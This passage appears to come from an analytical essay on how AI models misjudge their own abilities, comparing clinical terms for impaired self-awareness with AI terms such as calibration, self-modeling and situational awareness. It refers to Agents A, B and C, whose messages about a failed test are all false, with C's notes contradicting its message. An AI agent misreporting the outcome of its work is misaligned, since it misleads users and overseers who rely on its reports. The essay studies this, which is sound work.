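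The bookkeeper differs from the new model in two important ways. Her self-image was once true of her, whereas the model was never one of those earlier systems. Her abilities have also declined, so an old self-image makes her overrate herself. New models can usually do more than old ones, so old descriptions should make them underrate themselves. Tang and colleagues describe an agent that did so when it declined to take a screenshot although it had a tool for it. But models more often overrate themselves, which descriptions of weaker systems cannot explain.

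Some of the errors models make about themselves seem to come from text about people rather than from outdated information about the models. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks. The typical estimate was about six times too long for GPT-5 and nearly four times too long for GPT-4o. Models learn from their training data how long people take to write a program, but while they work they have no information about their own speed.

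Fine-tuning can produce a closer match to the bookkeeper. *Strangers to Themselves* describes how training models on records of their own behaviour also changed that behaviour. Suppose a model gives in to users' objections 60% of the time, and its developers train it to state this figure. If the training lowers the rate to 40%, the stated figure describes the model's earlier behaviour. The developers could measure the new rate and retrain the model, but each round might change the behaviour again.

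A better solution may be to let the model read an up-to-date record before it answers, as the bookkeeper could consult a diary. When models saw records of how they had behaved in other situations, the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour rose from 0.04 to 0.19. A different model given the same records predicted their behaviour better, at 0.28, so the improvement came from the records and not from any special access the models had to themselves.

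### Rival vocabularies

AI researchers already have terms for much of this. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds. Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, and the term is also common in neurology. For example, *The neurological implications of metacognition* treats anosognosia as a metacognitive impairment. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses "self-modeling" for any match between a model's self-reports and its behaviour, whether the match comes from internal access, clues in the prompt or general knowledge of AI.

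Other schemes are broader. *AwarenessBench* divides awareness into metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) describes five levels of situational awareness, from recognising that one is an AI to predicting one's own behaviour and the limits of one's reasoning. These levels differ mostly in what the system knows about, unlike Crosson's, which all concern the same deficit and differ in when the person knows about it.

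| Vocabulary | What it captures better than the clinical terms | What it misses about Agents A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The size of an error in confidence | They never gave a probability |
| Monitoring and control | The difference between noticing a problem (monitoring) and acting on it (control) | Whether they could have foreseen the problem |
| Self-modeling | Accurate self-description, whatever its source | Whether they registered the failed test |
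| Situational awareness | Facts about the surroundings, such as the missing database | Why C's notes and message disagree |
| Faithful reporting | Whether the message matches the record | The differences between them, since all three messages are equally false |

The distinction between monitoring and control is the strongest alternative to the clinical vocabulary. It explains the difference between Agents B and C better than the three levels do, because B failed to notice the problem, while C noticed it but did not act on it properly. Situational awareness also fits in one respect, since the missing database is a fact about the computer and the same agents could run the tests on another computer.

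A user who only wants to know whether to trust a message needs to know only whether the agent reports faithfully. A developer who wants to prevent the next false message needs to know more. Crosson's scheme helps because it links when an agent registers a problem to the kinds of compensation it can use. The developer can use that link without the clinical names, for example by describing Agent B as poor at error recognition and having another program check its reports.
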